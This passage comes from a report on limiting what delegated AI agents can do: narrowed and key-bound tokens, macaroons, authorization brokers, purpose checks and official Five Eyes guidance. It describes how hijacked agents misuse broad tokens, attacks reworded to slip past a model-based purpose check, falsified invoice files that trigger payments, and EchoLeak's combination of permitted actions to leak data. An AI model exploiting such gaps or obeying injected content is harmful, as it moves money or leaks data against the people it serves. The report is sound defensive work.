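3. The server checks that the assistant's own token covers the payment. It then issues a token that names the employee as the person behind the request and the payment agent as the one acting, and lists the assistant as an earlier link in the chain.
4. The server ties the new token to a cryptographic key that only the payment agent holds and makes it expire in, say, five minutes.
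5. The payment agent presents the token and proves that it has the key. The payment system checks the signature, key, expiry time and permitted action, then makes the payment and logs the whole chain.

Steps 2 and 3 use token exchange, a standard by Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693). The standard makes narrowing optional, so the company has to enforce it on its own server.

Step 4 addresses token theft. Anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, as the thieves did with the tokens of Drift's customers. If a token is bound to a key, a thief needs the key as well. Two standards bind tokens to keys. With mutual TLS, the payment agent proves its identity when it opens a connection, and with DPoP it signs each request. Neither standard helps if an attacker steals the key along with the token or takes control of the agent that holds them.

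A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can act. It also forces the payment agent to return to the server for later work, so the server can refuse if the employee has since stopped the task.

Some tokens allow an agent to narrow its authority without contacting the server. One kind, the macaroon, uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and some text into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. The server starts with a secret key *k* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, permissions). It gives the assistant the list of permissions and *s*₀. To limit the token to Acme Ltd, the assistant computes:

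*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only Acme Ltd")

It then gives the payment agent the permissions, the restriction and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀ to itself. The payment agent can add another restriction in the same way. It cannot remove the existing one, because that would require *s*₀, which it cannot calculate from *s*₁. The server checks the token by repeating the calculation from *k*.

### An authorization broker

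Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) report in *Delegation Without Trust* that common tools for building agents do little by default to limit what those agents can do. They assumed that an attacker completely controls the model and asked whether the rest of the system still limits what the model can do. They ran a test program in LangGraph, examined the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification.

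LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen did not restrict agents by default. If a hijacked agent requested a tool outside its task, the tool would run unless the developer had added a check. This is a missing feature, since none of the three claims to be an authorization system. MCP offered partial protection. Its rules call for short-lived tokens that work only on a particular server, but they do not require an agent to pass on less authority than it has when it delegates to another. Later versions of any of the four may behave differently.

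Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks every request. When an agent delegates, the broker exchanges the agent's token for one with narrower permissions, ties the new token to its holder and records the chain of delegation. In one test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

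A simulation tested what a compromised sub-agent could do in a system with 8,100 possible actions, using 2,000 random scenarios. When agents passed the same broad token along the chain, the sub-agent could always perform all 8,100 actions. When the tokens were narrowed, it could perform an average of 1.5.

The ratio of 5,400 to one depends on the size of the simulation. With only 100 possible actions, the same tasks would have given a ratio of about 67 to one. As Dantuluri and Sundi point out, the more useful result is that a narrowed token limits a sub-agent's reach to its task, however large the company's systems are. This limit follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the program enforces it correctly.

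Several limits make the result weaker evidence about real systems:

- The environment was synthetic, and no language model was running.
- The broker had the correct scope for each task, which is hard to work out in practice. If the scope includes too much, the broker will enforce the wrong limit.
- The broker relies on a separate system to verify each agent's identity. In one test, an attacker who could pass as the rightful holder was able to use a stolen token.
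- Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the test program, so others cannot easily repeat the results.

### Other ways to control delegation

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) also has a trusted server narrow authority at every step of delegation. It adds checks on which operations an agent calls, what kind of output it returns and whether each subtask matches the user's original purpose. On a benchmark of 516 scenarios that Patil designed, the combined checks caught every attack and blocked no legitimate work.

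The check of a task's purpose was much weaker than the others. It uses a language model to compare task descriptions, and at first it caught only 1.7% of malicious tasks. Training on 190 examples raised this to 88.3%, but it caught only 3 of 23 attacks that Patil reworded to sound harmless. The fixed rules still limited what those attacks could do. Software can therefore reliably check whether an agent is allowed to make a payment, but checking whether the employee wanted it is much harder.

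Patil also varies how quickly a cancelled permission takes effect. High-risk tools check with the server before every action, so cancellation stops the next action. Medium-risk tools check at intervals and can keep working after a cancellation until the next check.

An agent's permissions may need to change even if nobody has revoked them. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers an attacker who takes over an orchestrator after it has delegated work. The sub-agents still hold valid tokens, but their instructions may now come from the attacker. In the paper's model, a warning about one agent reduces what related agents can do, while unrelated tasks continue. An agent's permissions can never expand beyond the actions delegated to it. The paper presents a design with worked examples, and the design depends on another system to detect the attack.

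In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose checking conditions each time an agent acts, because the contents of an OAuth token do not change after the server issues it. For example, an employee could let an agent read their mailbox only while the agent is on the company's network. Like the broker, this method enforces the limits people set but cannot check whether those limits suit the task.

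### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint advice on agents. The document, from which several of the earlier scenarios come, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also advises companies never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do the job. Other recommendations bear directly on the permissions compared here:

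| Permission | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Write access | Human approval before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records. A way to restore an earlier state. No write access to logs |
| Credentials | A separate identity and key for each agent. Credentials that expire when the job is done, and fresh proof of identity before each privileged action |
| Delegation | No delegation without approval unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Separate roles for agents that coordinate, read and act |

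The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise that designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend giving agents more access gradually, and putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

Much of this guidance fits the experimental evidence. Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, and requiring human approval only for high-impact actions reduces the number of requests people must read. But the guidance is expert advice and includes no measurements of how well each recommendation works. For example, it recommends having several agents approve actions of moderate importance, but agents that use the same model may all make the same mistake.

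The advice to avoid sensitive tasks, taken literally, would rule out most uses of the invoice assistant. Versions 2, 3 and 4 move money, and even version 1 reads confidential prices. A company that wants any of these versions would have to accept more risk than the agencies recommend.

### Weighing the lost work

A safeguard that blocks half of an agent's tasks may still be worthwhile if people can do the blocked ones. Suppose a company gives the invoice assistant 1,000 tasks a month, and data-flow rules cut the number it completes from 840 to 500, the same proportions as with FIDES. If staff need ten minutes for each of the 340 tasks it no longer completes, they spend about 57 extra hours a month, which costs about £20,000 a year at £30 an hour. The rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one £20,000 fraud a year.

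These figures are invented except for the completion rates, which come from a 2024 model on a benchmark. A newer model would probably lose fewer tasks, and a company whose work rarely depends on outside documents might lose almost none. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the system, writing rules and dealing with false alarms.

Narrowed credentials should interfere less with useful work than data-flow rules do, because they block only actions outside the task. Their scope is hard to set, since the agent cannot finish the task if the scope is too narrow, and a scope that is too broad gives less protection. None of the tests of delegation credentials measured how often people set the scope correctly.

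Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* reports that in 10,000 simulated attacks, an agent with access to one system was safe but not much use, while one with broad access was useful but vulnerable. Auth0, which sells identity software, proposes solving this with permissions that change with each task. The simulation gives some support for a trade-off between usefulness and safety, but the article's text does not include the figures needed to judge how large the trade-off is.

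### What these limits leave open

Restricting an agent to its task cannot stop an attacker who gets it to do that task with false information. Garby and colleagues built a system that let the planning model approve some uses of untrusted data in advance, since many tasks are impossible otherwise. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

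The agent had permission to make a payment, and the user had told it to trust the file. The software could have blocked the payment only by refusing all payments based on such files. Garby and colleagues stopped this kind of attack by removing the planner's ability to approve untrusted data, but task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% for one model and from 65% to 54% for another. They note that other teams' defences encountered the same kind of attack.

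For the invoice assistant, the equivalent is a convincing invoice with a criminal's bank details. A token limited to one payment of the exact amount would not help if the amount and the account both came from the false invoice. The company would need to check the account number against a record the sender could not have changed, or phone the supplier on a known number.

Harm can also come from combining actions that are each permitted. Auth0 points out that in EchoLeak, Copilot was allowed to read the company's files and to send requests to approved Microsoft addresses, and doing both leaked data. The invoice assistant may have permission to update a supplier's bank details and to pay suppliers. An attacker who got it to do both could redirect a payment without exceeding either permission.

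Data-flow rules can block some combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending it to an outsider. A company could also hold payments to any account that has changed in the past week. But someone must anticipate each dangerous combination, and the number of possibilities grows quickly with each added step. With ten tools, there are 90 ways to use two different ones in order and 720 ways to use three. Delegation adds more, because the steps may be divided between agents whose separate permissions all look safe.
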